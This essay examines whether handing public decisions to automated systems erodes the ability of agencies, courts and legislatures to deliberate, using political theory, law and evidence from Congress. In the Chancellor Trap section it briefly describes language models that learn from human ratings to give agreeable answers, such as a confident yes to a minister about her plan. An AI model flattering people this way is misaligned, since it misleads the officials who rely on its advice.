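# Institutional deliberative capacity and whether delegating decisions to automated systems can erode it

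## What institutional deliberative capacity is and what losing it would mean

Institutional deliberative capacity is the ability of a public body, such as a legislature, agency or court, to deliberate, justify its decisions and revise them when someone shows they are wrong. To deliberate is to weigh the reasons for and against a decision with others before making it. The term comes from political theory, where scholars mostly apply it to parliaments and citizens' assemblies, but two officials in a tax office also deliberate when they disagree about a deduction and one persuades the other.

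Public bodies now hand part of this work to automated decision systems, meaning software that makes, recommends, scores or drafts a decision. These range from fixed rules (refuse if income exceeds a threshold) to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can also write the letter of refusal. Delegation means handing over all or part of a decision while keeping formal responsibility for it. Whether delegation erodes an agency's ability to decide is a separate question from whether the software decides well. An agency with a good system might make fewer mistakes than before, but its staff might still be less able to explain a decision or to keep making decisions if a court ordered them to switch the system off.

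### From political systems to a single office

The political theorist John Dryzek gave the idea of deliberative capacity its most influential form in *Democratization as Deliberative Capacity Building* (2009), where he used it to judge how democratic a whole country is. In *Defending Democracy Through Deliberative Capacity Building* (2025), an essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, he writes that a political system has this capacity to the extent that its institutions and public forums make room for deliberation that is "authentic, inclusive, and consequential". Deliberation is authentic when people reflect on what they hear, nobody coerces anyone, and each side offers reasons the other could take seriously. It is inclusive when all the relevant points of view have a voice, and consequential when it affects the decision or what happens in society afterwards. Members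 of a parliament who debate carefully after their party leaders have settled the vote may meet the first two conditions, but they fail the third.

Dryzek counts parliaments and constitutional courts among the places where reformers could build this capacity. The idea is harder to apply to ordinary administration. In *Deliberating Like a State*, the political scientist Rikki Dean (2023) warns that theorists designed these standards for law-making and cannot simply apply them to departments and agencies. People judge an agency largely by whether it delivers and at what cost, and careful deliberation can get in the way. When British officials brought a deliberative Citizens' Council into the appraisal of medical technologies, the public protested about how quickly new treatments became available. Officials also answer to more people than the citizen in front of them. A civil servant in a ministry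 owes the minister frank advice, often in private; a central banker has to convince other economists; a teacher or police officer answers to managers and to the profession.

The three criteria can apply to a single institution if they are limited to that institution's own decisions and allow for speed and cost. In a court, they require that judges keep an open mind until both parties have spoken and that argument can still change the judgment. In a legislature, opponents of a bill need a real chance to amend it. In an agency, the affected person's evidence has to be included in the file, and an official has to be able to disagree with a superior and sometimes win. The criteria don't require discussion of every routine case, so an agency whose staff rarely deliberate may still have plenty of capacity if they can deliberate when a case calls for it.

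A benefits office is a convenient example. *The Automated Welfare State*, a book chapter on Australian social services, describes automated decision-making as the most common form of AI in that field, including in income support. Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, lists unemployment and childcare benefits among the decisions for which public authorities increasingly use such systems. The office in this example has 100 caseworkers who each decide 20 claims a week, for a total of 2,000. Most claims are straightforward, but in one, a man may lose his disability payment because he missed an assessment, and he says he was in hospital that day.

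### What the capacity consists of

Handling that claim well takes individual skill, because the caseworker has to notice that the date on the hospital letter does not match the date of the assessment. She also relies on knowledge that colleagues share, as when someone at the next desk remembers that this hospital dates its letters by the day of discharge. She needs records and procedures, since the file has to contain the letter and the office's guidance has to define what counts as a good excuse. She also needs time. If her load rises from 20 claims in a 40-hour week to 60, her time for each falls from two hours to 40 minutes, and the phone call to the hospital is probably the first thing she drops. Finally, she needs enough standing that she can decline to sign the refusal and her manager will listen.

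The first three parts resemble public administration scholar Christopher Pollitt's account of institutional memory, which Cosstick (2021) summarises in *Is Institutional Memory in Decline?*, a report of a Cambridge seminar. Pollitt located memory in the experience of current staff, in filing systems, in routines and standard procedures, and in the norms of the institution's culture. Corbett, Grube and colleagues (2020), in *Institutional Memory as Storytelling*, find this account too static. They see memory as stories held by people in and around government. If they are right, an office could keep every file and still lose the knowledge of what the files mean.

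Pollitt was writing about memory and so did not cover time or standing. On standing, *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) usefully pairs refusal with revision. Refusing helps only if people can do something afterwards, and an opt-out that brings delay or suspicion exists in name only. The same is true for a caseworker who may reject the computer's recommendation but misses her weekly target whenever she does.

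An institution can recover some of these parts faster than others. A manager can restore time with the next budget, but training a skilled caseworker may take years. The institutional atrophy argument, that abilities decline when nobody uses them, applies most directly to skill and shared knowledge.

### How officials deliberate over a case

Administrative deliberation starts with discretion, the room the law leaves for judgment. Suppose a statute stops a claimant's payment for missing an assessment without "good reason", but doesn't define the term. Somebody has to decide whether a hospital stay counts, and whether it still counts if the claimant could have phoned. Dean observes that both policy officials and front-line staff have this discretion, because elections settle broad programmes and seldom touch everyday decisions.

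The caseworker then writes down her reasons, which requires her to have some and gives the claimant something to answer. Yao distinguishes giving reasons from technical transparency, arguing that a probability score, or a list of the factors behind it, helps only where people can test it. A claimant can do very little with a score of 0.82 for non-compliance, but if he learns that the office has no proof of his admission, he can send it.

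If he does, the case goes to internal review, in which another official looks at the file afresh and may replace the decision. If that fails, he can appeal to a tribunal or court outside the office. A successful appeal corrects his case, and it can also improve later decisions if somebody in the office reads the ruling and changes the guidance for claimants who were in hospital. Each stage relies on the one before. A reviewer cannot check the reasons for a decision if the file contains none, and will tend to reach the same decision if they consult the same score that led to the refusal.

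### Four degrees of delegation

Røhl distinguishes six types of automated decision-making in administration. A coarser division into four is enough to show where officials can still deliberate.

| Degree of delegation | What the software produces | What the caseworker does |
|---|---|---|
| Draft or summary | A digest of the file, or a draft of the decision letter | Decides, and can go back to the full file |
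| Score | A number or category, such as a high risk of fraud | Weighs the score with other evidence and decides |
| Default | A decision that stands unless someone changes it | Lets it stand or overrides it |
| Fully automated decision | A decision that takes effect at once | Nothing, unless someone asks for a review |

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's output. The table runs from less delegation to more, but the risk to deliberation does not rise evenly from row to row. Even a summary can impair deliberation, because if it omits the hospital letter, the caseworker never learns that there is anything to weigh. Full automation may leave some human practice untouched. Suppose the software decides 1,400 simple claims and caseworkers decide the other 600 without seeing any output. The hand-decided share, the fraction of cases that people decide without seeing the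 system's output, is 30%. If the software instead scores all 2,000 claims and a caseworker signs every one, the hand-decided share is zero, even though a person has made every decision.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) report in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* that in many bureaucracies algorithms mainly assist human decision-makers, especially where the consequences are grave. Officials are the safeguard in such arrangements, and the standard worry about them is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it.

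A low override rate does not prove automation bias. Suppose the system gives a wrong recommendation in 100 of the 2,000 claims, and caseworkers override 60 recommendations, or 3%. They have caught half the errors if 50 of those overrides were of wrong recommendations, but only one in twenty if five were. To detect the bias, a researcher has to know which recommendations were wrong and whether staff had the evidence to recognize that.

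Automation bias also differs from a loss of capacity. A caseworker who approves an automated system's recommendations without checking them may still decide cases as well as ever when the system is down. She might lose that ability after years of not checking, but that is a further claim and needs its own evidence.

Delegation can also add to capacity. If summaries save each caseworker an hour a day and management lets her keep it, she can use the time to ring the hospital. Røhl studied Danish authorities, partly through interviews with 43 policy makers and practitioners, and concludes that automation tends both to support and to undermine good administration. In Røhl's data, the undermining effects seem to arise by themselves, while the supportive ones seldom do.

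### Challenges from inside and from outside

Contestation means challenging a decision with reasons. Contestation skill is the knowledge and practice needed to see that a decision may be wrong and to argue against it. Officials contest decisions from inside the institution when they override a system's output, raise a doubt with a supervisor or report that a rule in the software misstates the law. Affected people contest decisions from outside, usually with help from an advice worker or lawyer, and courts decide some of these disputes.

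The two kinds of contestation can change independently. Caseworkers might lose the habit of questioning a score while welfare lawyers become expert at challenging it. Yao warns of the reverse, where a community may keep a few experts while most of the people affected have no usable way to get reasons or a remedy. Yao argues that nobody needs to understand everything, but enough ability has to survive among affected people, intermediaries such as caseworkers and lawyers, and the wider public and professional communities.

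*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) puts more weight on outside pressure. It argues that collective protest can correct a system in a way that no internal feedback mechanism can, because protest subjects the system's own criteria to democratic scrutiny. It also argues that agencies resist correction because admitting a failure damages their reputation and may commit them to audits, retraining and the suspension or replacement of the software. That seems right about incentives, but outside pressure is not enough, because when the man with the hospital letter wins his appeal, somebody in the office still has to understand why he won.

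### What a claim of capacity loss must show

Capacity loss is a decline in what an institution can do without the automated system, compared with what it could do before. Showing that it has happened requires a baseline, a decline from it, a link between the decline and delegation, and a way to exclude other explanations.

Some striking claims pass none of these tests. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) concludes that human capacity will decay past recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures come from a simulation. Sahoo chose the rates of erosion and did not measure the starting capacity of any real institution, so the figures show what would happen if those rates were correct.

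We can't assume that institutions had a high capacity for deliberation before automation. Dennis Grube, the political scientist whose seminar Cosstick reports, doubts that the civil service ever remembered well, and points out that the Fulton Report complained of high staff turnover in 1968. Stark, Gajurel and colleagues (2026), in *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government*, find that bureaucracies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom cannot always recall or use what they once knew. Deliberative capacity is also hard to measure. Finished decisions are poor evidence of it once software drafts them because, as Yao argues, a polished document no longer shows that anyone understood it. A fair test in the benefits office would have caseworkers decide a set of old claims without the system, then explain each decision and respond to an objection.

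Repeating the test some years later would reveal any decline. Staff would need a few days to readjust, because almost anyone is clumsy just after losing a familiar tool. Forgetting alone would not prove that an institution had lost deliberative capacity. *Institutional Amnesia and Public Administration* (Stark and colleagues), which draws on 1,608 survey responses and 75 interviews, found that lost memory led officials to recycle old ideas and relearn how to find information, but sometimes also created better conditions for tackling old problems.

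A researcher could test whether delegation caused a decline by comparing the types of claim that the office handed over with the types that caseworkers kept. A decline only in the delegated types would be evidence that delegation was responsible, while a general decline would suggest other causes. Pollitt blamed the decline of institutional memory on staff turnover, constant changes of IT, reorganisation, and a habit of rewarding management skill over knowledge. Automation can involve two of these causes, since an automated system is itself a change of IT and often arrives with a reorganisation.

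Staff turnover alone can look like capacity loss. Suppose experienced caseworkers decide 90% of the test claims correctly and new ones 60%. With 90 experienced and 10 new staff, the office averages 87%. If departures leave it with 60 experienced and 40 new, the average drops to 78%, even though no individual has become worse. Turnover on this scale is realistic. Cosstick cites a report by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, in which between 10% and 45% of senior civil servants left their departments in 2016–17, depending on the department. Researchers could compare the office with a similar one that has the same turnover and budget but no automated system. If the second office's average fell by seven points, delegation could explain only two points of the first office's nine-point drop.

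Managers may let experienced staff go because the software seems to make them unnecessary. In that case, delegation erodes capacity partly through turnover, and subtracting turnover from the comparison would hide that effect. Researchers therefore have to find out why people left, and likewise why budgets were cut.

A different difficulty arises when skill moves from one group to another without an overall loss. Suppose caseworkers forget the finer points of the disability rules while the ten designers who maintain the software learn them thoroughly. If the designers work for the office, and a reviewer can ask them why the system refused the man in hospital, the office may have lost nothing. If they work for a contractor who treats the rules in the code as a trade secret, the skill still exists, but neither the reviewer nor the claimant can use it.

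## Arguments from political theory and law

John Stuart Mill's case for democracy includes the worry that people lose public abilities they no longer use. In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he examines a common saying of his day, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good monarch could be guaranteed. Mill doubts that any monarch could know enough for the job, but he imagines a despot who governs wisely and oppresses nobody, and asks what kind of people would live under such a ruler.

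Mill argues that even the best despot would rule "a mentally passive people". Hardly anyone, he says, takes the trouble to think a question through when the conclusion will have no effect, or trains for work that nobody will ever let them do. Ordinary people under a despot therefore stop working out what they think about public affairs, and their ability to do so declines. They also stop caring about their country because they have nothing to do for it. Mill allows for exceptions. Scholars might still study for love of the subject, and the officials who carry out the despot's orders would learn something about government.

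Mill's officials kept their skills because they had to do the despot's work. An automated decision system takes over some of that work, so officials may lose their skills too. Other differences weaken the comparison. A benefits office usually delegates only some of its decisions, and unlike the despot's subjects, it keeps the legal power to decide and can switch the system off. Mill was also thinking largely of people who never develop an ability because they grow up with no occasion to use it. A caseworker with fifteen years' experience would have to lose an ability she already has, which may take much longer. Mill's argument therefore applies better to new recruits than to veterans.

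### Institutional atrophy

Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics, and the sociologist Jenny Davis extend the idea from people to institutions. A state suffers what they call "institutional atrophy" when its capacity to examine its own conduct and reform itself weakens through disuse and neglect. They focus on the decision to go to war, where they expect governments to rely increasingly on machine-learning systems that forecast an enemy's actions or interpret signs of an attack, while people keep the final decision. An American special forces unit and its contractors tried out one such system, Raven Sentry, in Afghanistan between 2019 and 2021. It reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with 70% accuracy.

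In their view, such systems threaten institutional learning, which has two stages. First, an institution deliberates about what it did and what followed, and commits to change. It then alters its rules or structure so that it behaves differently whatever its individual members believe. A minister who takes office ten years later inherits the new procedure even if she has never heard of the mistake that led to it.

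Erskine and Davis illustrate both stages with the British inquiry into the 2003 Iraq War. Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced it in 2009, and its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, reported seven years later. The inquiry found that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. It set out lessons for how ministers should decide such questions together. In 2017 the National Security Adviser described changes under way in how departments shared information, challenged advice and reviewed failing strategies. Erskine and Davis don't claim that the reforms will last or prevent another unjustified war.

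Erskine and Davis expect four obstacles to such learning once AI systems feed into decisions at many levels of government. The systems disrupt existing structures by sending information along new routes, and people who used to review one another's work may no longer see it. Erskine and Davis concede that this disruption may be temporary, since a government can redraw its lines of responsibility. The systems also obscure how the government reached a decision. An inquiry may find that a model rated an attack as likely, but if even the developers cannot explain the rating, the inquiry cannot tell what needs fixing.

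The third obstacle is institutional automation bias, in which deference to computers becomes part of an organisation's procedures. In its weak form, many individuals each trust the output too readily, and their errors compound as each office uses the previous office's analysis as evidence. In the strong form, a department shortens the time it allows for checking forecasts because they are usually right. Staff come to see the check as redundant, and eventually the department abolishes it. The fourth obstacle is magnified conservatism. All large organisations resist change, and a system trained on past records adds to that resistance because it tends not to suggest anything unprecedented.

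Only some of these harms are atrophy in the ordinary sense. An unexplained rating blocks an inquiry on the first day, before any ability has had time to decline, and later decisions avoid the problem if the government stops using the model. Delegation causes this harm without reducing capacity. Abolishing the check is closer to atrophy, because a department that switches off its system after ten years may no longer have the staff or the routine to examine a forecast.

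Human decisions can also be obscure. Chilcot's team had to reconstruct ministers' thinking from papers and testimony, whereas investigators can rerun a stored model with different inputs. The conservatism argument applies well to a risk score fitted to old cases, but less well to a language model that can read a new regulation and draft several responses to it.

Erskine and Davis describe their argument as a provocation and a preliminary framework for others to test. They offer no data showing that any state has learned less since adopting such systems. Researchers could look for such data in a more ordinary setting, such as a benefits office, by comparing how long it took to change its guidance before and after automation when a tribunal found that it had wrongly refused claimants who were in hospital.

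### Expertise and the authority of agencies

Hartzog and Silbey (2026), two law professors at Boston University, make the much stronger claim in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that current AI systems are a death sentence for civic institutions. They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and values of fields such as law, journalism and higher education, as well as the organisations that embody them. They think the damage comes from using AI as its designers intended, not from misuse.

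They argue that AI erodes expertise because an institution's knowledge passes from one employee to her successor, who adapts it to new circumstances. If software replaces the successor, nobody receives the knowledge. They say AI also short-circuits decisions by removing the points at which people would have stopped to reflect or object, and leaves moral choices to the system's developers. Finally, they argue that it isolates people, who then lose the solidarity and the room for good-faith argument on which institutions depend. In a benefits office, a caseworker who asks a chatbot about the date on a hospital letter may get a good answer, but the colleague she would otherwise have asked doesn't hear about the case.

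In their expertise argument, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI harms an institution whether it is right or wrong. When it is right, staff become less skilled and less valued, and when it is wrong, people have to spend effort repairing its mistakes. Evidence about a system's accuracy therefore cannot count against their argument, though evidence about staff skill could. They have little evidence that skill declines, and rely mainly on a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported on their own effort and critical thinking.

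They also consider the damage inevitable, because people cannot resist shortcuts indefinitely and institutions face constant pressure to save money. Yet they mention a case which shows that institutions that foresee a dependence can sometimes avoid it. When companies selling legal databases offered law schools cheap access on condition that the schools train students on their products, universities responded by building free public databases of law.

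Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, make a narrower argument about authority. The United States Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, but Congress passes much of that power to agencies. The usual justification is that the world is complicated and changes quickly, and agencies have expert staff who can respond to it. Courts have deferred to agencies for much the same reason. Calo and Citron argue that this justification fails if an agency hands its decisions to software that its own staff do not understand, because the agency has then given up the expertise for which it received its power. In some of the court cases they discuss, officials admitted that they did not understand the software their agencies used.

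Before Calo and Citron, most legal scholars asked how to restore the rights that people lose when a machine replaces an official, such as the right to an explanation. Calo and Citron ask why the agency should have the power at all. They don't want to abolish agencies, and they recognise that many turned to automation because legislatures underfunded them. They recommend that an agency adopt a technology only where it strengthens the expertise and flexibility that justify the agency's existence.

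The argument depends partly on whether agencies that buy software actually lose their experts. They may instead keep them and assign them the hard cases, or hire people who can test the software. American agencies have also lost some of the authority that came with their expertise for reasons that have little to do with software. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, recounts how the Supreme Court withdrew judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of law in 2024 and ended the independence of many expert commissions in June 2026. Over the same two years, agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, several hundred of which they classed as high-impact. If Calo and Citron are right, agencies are weakening their remaining claim to authority when they most need it.

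### The Chancellor Trap

An agency could keep its experts and its legal authority and still lose control of its decisions. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) bases this possibility on the history of imperial China, where emperors held the right to decide but could not read everything that reached the palace. Niu distinguishes the formal right to decide (*auctoritas*) from the practical capacity to govern (*potestas*), and argues that this capacity can shift to whoever prepares the papers without changing who holds the formal right.

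Whoever prepares the papers controls three things. One is routing, or which documents arrive and when. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors had palace eunuchs carry urgent military messages to bypass the slow civil service, and the eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Niu sees the same power in retrieval systems, which search an archive and pass only the top-ranked documents to a language model or its user. If the system passes on ten documents and ranks the hospital letter eleventh, the caseworker will not know the letter exists.

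The first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister in 1380 to gather all power for himself. There was too much paperwork for one person to handle, and secretaries began drafting a reply to each document on an attached slip of paper. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own answer, and approving was much easier.

Suppose a caseworker needs two minutes to read and approve a draft decision, and another 40 to check it against the file. If her manager expects 300 decisions in a 40-hour week, reading the drafts takes 10 hours, which leaves 30 hours, enough to check 45 of them. She has to approve the other 255 on trust, even if she is as skilled and conscientious as ever. Niu adds that the risk of blame also encourages approval, since an official who overrides the system and is wrong bears the responsibility alone, while one who follows it can blame the system.

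The remaining power lies in performance signals, the measures from which people or machines learn what counts as good work. In a story from the Qin court, the minister Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and later punished the officials who had said it was a deer. Niu compares this with the training of language models on human ratings. If raters prefer agreeable answers, training rewards agreement, and the model may answer with a confident yes when a government minister asks whether her plan will work.

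Niu also tests one implication of the theory with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them, countries that digitise further should have fewer publicly recorded AI incidents. Niu measures digitisation with a United Nations index of online public services, and incidents by whether the AI Incident Database, which draws largely on news reports, has any entry for that country in that year. Niu compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend.

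Across 80 country-years, the coefficient on the index is −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498. The index runs from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.1 is associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. The result is significant only at the 10% level. In a second model it is significant at the usual 5% level, but that model can use only countries where the outcome changed during the period, which leaves six countries and 48 observations. Digitisation has no clear relation to the number of incidents per inhabitant.

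This is weak support. Ten countries are few for such a method, and the 80 observations contain less information than their number suggests because the United Nations publishes its index only every second year. The database also includes failures by private companies, which a government's online services are unlikely to conceal. More seriously, the outcome measures publicity. A country may have no recorded incidents because its officials catch mistakes early, because they hide them, or because journalists were covering other things. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish a safe administration from one whose failures go unreported, and calls the study a plausibility probe. In any case, the study does not measure deliberative capacity.

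The theory deserves a better test. Some agencies could log the documents that a system found but left out, then check whether routing hides certain kinds of evidence. Managers could also vary how long staff have to check each draft and see whether those with more time catch more of the wrong ones.

### If the system works perfectly

Niu's caseworker needs time to check drafts because some are wrong. Yao removes that reason by imagining an AI that performs every task flawlessly once someone has set its goals. Mill imagined an infallible despot for much the same reason. If the objection to delegation still holds when the ruler makes no mistakes, it can't be resolved by finding a better ruler.

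Yao calls the remaining danger "capacity dissolution". Decisions and documents are still produced, but the practice that allowed people to explain, contest or repair them fades. This differs from ordinary loss of skill. Most people can no longer calculate with logarithm tables, and this does little harm. The loss matters more when a task that seemed to be only a means to a product also taught people to judge. A trainee who writes refusal letters, for example, learns which reasons hold up. If software writes the letters perfectly, the office may notice no loss, but in ten years it may have no one who can say whether "good reason" should cover a hospital stay.

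According to Yao, this can happen even where specialists keep their skills, the system performs well and a formal right of appeal exists. That makes the idea broad and hard to measure. Yao names five capacities to look for: setting goals, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising an arrangement, and taking part in shared practices. These overlap, and Yao offers them as a conceptual scheme, not a tested scale. The thought experiment also assumes part of its conclusion, because Yao stipulates that the perfect system has no rightful authority to choose goals, which already implies that people must remain able to choose them.

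Sahoo supplies a mechanism by which institutions might stop exercising such capacities, called policy myopia. AI systems that compete for attention amplify visible crises, so governments move money and experts from prevention to emergency response. Deliberation then looks slow, officials delegate more, and the people who could have objected leave. Meanwhile the systems go on pursuing the values of the year in which someone specified them. Sahoo expresses the loss of capacity in an equation:

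C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − αU)

C is the capacity of people in the institution to contest and change what the system recommends. D is the share of decisions delegated, and U is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, values informed by studies of outsourcing, privatisation and individual forgetting. With these values, an institution that delegates every decision and never uses its capacity loses 17% of it each year, and half in under four years. One that delegates half its decisions and uses its capacity every year loses 4% a year, and half in about 17 years.

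The term in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity can fall or stay level but cannot rise. The equation leaves out the training of new staff. An institution that delegates a tenth of its work and practises constantly still declines for ever, at 0.8% a year. Any positive rates of loss would produce a decline, because nothing in the equation opposes it. This weakens Sahoo's claim that the conclusion is robust, which rests on the point of no return arriving under every setting tried, after 8 to 50 years. The argument that recovery is impossible has to come from outside the equation. Sahoo argues that rebuilding expertise would have to compete for money with crisis response and with systems that already work, which is plausible but not modelled.

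Sahoo also cites the American federal budget as historical support, claiming that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper puts the 2007 figure at about 86% of all federal spending, which would make the whole budget about $174 billion. The actual budget was more than ten times as large. Even if the figures were correct, they would show a shift in priorities, which would not be evidence about the effects of delegation to software.

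### Replies to the argument

No large institution could function without delegating. A minister signs letters she did not write, on subjects she has never studied, and voters hand law-making to representatives. The emperors Niu describes lost control to secretaries and eunuchs many centuries before computers existed. Delegation by itself does not destroy the ability to govern, or institutions would have lost most of that ability before AI.

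This reply defeats any version of the argument that treats delegation as harmful in itself, but a narrower version survives. When a minister relies on officials, the officials learn from the work, and the junior who drafts letters this year may run the department in twenty years. The skill moves from the minister to the officials, who keep it within the institution and pass it on. When software drafts the letters, the minister is no worse off, but no junior learns by drafting them. The difference would matter less if the office trained juniors in some other way, and whether offices do so is an empirical question.

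A related reply is that people can delegate decisions and still keep control as long as the supporting skills survive. Yao accepts this and uses democracy as the model. Citizens do not need to be able to draft statutes, because journalism, opposition parties, courts and public argument let them criticise and replace their representatives. Yao still worries that each successful delegation may remove another chance to learn the supporting skills, and that nobody notices until a case goes wrong.

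Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, answered Hartzog and Silbey by asking what they were comparing AI with. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who discusses the exchange for Jotwell, a site that reviews recent legal scholarship, agrees that Hartzog and Silbey describe institutions as they ought to work. Many people with a legal problem have no lawyer, so for them the alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help. For a claimant, the alternative may be an overworked official who reads the file for five minutes. Horwitz adds that respect for institutional roles was declining before these systems arrived, and likens AI to an accelerant on a house already on fire. He sees Perlman as applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and Hartzog and Silbey as taking precautions against a loss that might be irreversible. Precaution makes sense only if the loss would be hard to reverse,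 so the case for it depends largely on how quickly institutions can rebuild lost skills.

Caputo gives the most ambitious reply, arguing that AI could make government easier to inspect. Since the first federal railway commission in 1887, Caputo argues, new technologies have required expert agencies whose work judges, legislators and the public cannot follow. Courts therefore stopped asking whether a decision was correct and began asking whether the agency had kept a record, given reasons and followed the right procedure. These requirements accumulated until they became an obstacle themselves. A recent change to the limit on fine-particle pollution altered a single number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

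Caputo argues that the trap destroys "scrutability", the ability of outsiders to understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. A general-purpose AI could search those 700,000 comments, put the technical argument into plain language and show which assumptions the result depends on. The agency, courts and members of Congress could all use such tools. Caputo proposes pairing them with legal rules under which agencies would keep a dossier on each model they use, repeat the public process when a change to the model amounts to a change in the rule it applies, and earn deference from judges by having their systems audited.

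This reply applies directly to the Chancellor Trap, which depends on checking being slow. In the earlier example, the caseworker could check only 45 of her 300 drafts because each check took 40 minutes. If a second tool could find the relevant pages of the file and cut that to five minutes, she would have time to check all of them. This would help only if the second tool found what the first had missed. If both tools ranked the hospital letter eleventh, the faster checks would give her false confidence. Her manager would also have to leave her time for the checks, and could instead raise her target to 600.

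Scrutability is a weaker answer to atrophy, because it concerns what people can understand with AI's help, not what they can do without it. A judge who can question a 10,000-page record through a reliable tool is better informed than one who gives up and trusts the agency, and it would be odd to call that a decline. But the judge still needs to know what to ask. Caputo presents the scheme as a possibility and grants that the technology, the politics and the competence of agencies are uncertain. The institutions it proposes do not yet exist, so there is no more evidence for it than for the predictions of decline it is meant to answer.

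### Which premises evidence can test

Some of the disagreement is about values, so no experiment would settle it. Mill judged a government partly by the kind of people it produced, whereas someone who cares only about correct benefit payments will not mind passive officials. Calo and Citron assume that agencies are entitled to their power because of their expertise. A critic who thinks that authority comes from elections would be less troubled by an agency without experts, as long as the president answered for its actions.

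The other premises are claims about what people and institutions do.

| Argument | Premise that evidence can test | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | People do not develop judgment that they have no chance to use | Recruits trained alongside a system decide old claims unaided as well as earlier recruits did |
| Erskine and Davis | Institutions abandon checks on outputs that are usually right | Agencies still fund such checks ten years on, and still change their rules because of them |
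| Hartzog and Silbey | Software interrupts the passing on of knowledge between colleagues | Staff in automated offices consult each other as often, and know as much about unusual cases |
| Calo and Citron | Agencies that automate lose the people who understand the subject | Officials can explain the system's decisions in court and correct its errors |
| Niu | Officials approve wrong drafts because checking takes too long | Staff miss just as many errors when checking is quick |
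| Caputo | AI tools help outsiders find faults in an agency's reasoning | Reviewers with the tools miss as many planted errors as reviewers without them |

Mill's premise contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is that ability fades without exercise, and the second is that people won't exercise it seriously unless the result counts. If only the first is true, an office could protect its caseworkers' skills by giving them old cases to practise on every month. If the second is also true, the caseworkers will treat those cases as a chore because no claimant is waiting for the answer, and the office would have to let them decide some current cases.

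## Evidence from legislatures, juries and consultants

Researchers can check some of these premises by studying cases that don't involve automation. Congress dismissed much of its expert staff in 1995, American courts make ordinary citizens deliberate for a few hours or days, and public hospitals pay consultants for analysis that their own managers might have done. These cases help to show whether public bodies depend on their own people as much as the theorists suppose.

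### Congress after 1995

In 1994 the Republican Party won the House of Representatives for the first time in forty years, after promising to cut House committee staff by a third. Committee staff are the specialists who draft bills, find witnesses and read what federal agencies send to Congress. According to *Vital Statistics on Congress*, a Brookings Institution compilation, House committees employed roughly 2,000 people in 1994 and 1,250 in 1995, while Senate committee staff fell from about 950 to 730. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, shrank from more than 5,000 employees in 1992 to about 3,300 in 1999.

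Congress also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The office had about 140 permanent staff and had produced some 750 reports since the early 1970s on subjects such as missile defence and medical technology. Its staff brought together outside experts, explained the evidence and set out options without recommending one, which gave committees an independent basis for questioning technical claims by agencies and companies. The Government Accountability Office began to do similar assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019. Rebuilding took more than twenty years, though mainly because Congress chose not to pay for it sooner.

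The cuts of 1995 were part of a longer decline. In *Congress overwhelmed*, LaPira, Drutman and Kosar (2020) describe four decades in which members and committees worked with fewer and less expert staff, and judge that Congress failed to conduct vigorous investigations. *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices* (Crosson, Furnas and colleagues, 2021) used payroll records for 120,000 staff in 1,090 House members' offices and found that members have moved resources from legislation to representing constituents since the 1990s. Furnas and LaPira report in *Congressional Brain Drain* that the share of members' staff based in Washington fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to about 50%. An office can therefore keep its headcount and still lose people who understand legislation. LegBranch's summary of the same research describes Congress as a funnel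 into well-paid lobbying jobs, so a committee may have to get its information from a former employee who now works for an interested company.

Few voters noticed the decline. In a survey described by the political science site Good Authority, 85% of those who gave an answer thought congressional staff had grown over the previous twenty years, and about 2% thought it had shrunk.

It is harder to show that the cuts made Congress deliberate less. The new majority made many other changes in 1995, and Kosar (2020), in testimony to the House, warned that polarization and the priorities of party leaders also affect what Congress produces. The Senate, for example, has spent time confirming judges when it could have worked on bills. A simple comparison of hearings before and after 1995 could not separate the effect of the cuts from these other causes.

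The political scientists Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower avoid part of this problem by comparing many Congresses. Most scholars expect presidents to issue fewer executive orders when the opposing party controls Congress, because it will fight them in public. Bolton and Thrower argue that this depends on whether Congress has the staff and independent information to do so, according to LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity and Presidential Unilateralism*. They tested this on orders issued between 1905 and 2013. Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few professional staff, presidents issued more orders when they faced an opposing Congress. Afterwards, when its committees had permanent experts, they issued fewer. Bolton and Thrower's later book, *Checks in the Balance*, examines thousands of governors' orders and finds that governors, too, more easily bypass legislatures with little capacity,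 according to the Hoover Institution's summary.

This is the best evidence here that an institution needs its own capacity in order to challenge another. But the evidence is observational. The Second World War transformed the presidency in the same years, and states with well-staffed legislatures differ from other states in many ways. Executive orders also measure how restrained a president is, and so only indirectly measure how well legislators weigh reasons.

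The congressional evidence applies only partly to automation. Congress lost staff and got nothing in exchange, whereas a benefits office that automates gets a system that does some of the work. The evidence is therefore of little use for judging whether using software erodes skill. It is more relevant to what could happen if the office let its caseworkers go and then needed someone to dispute the supplier's claims.

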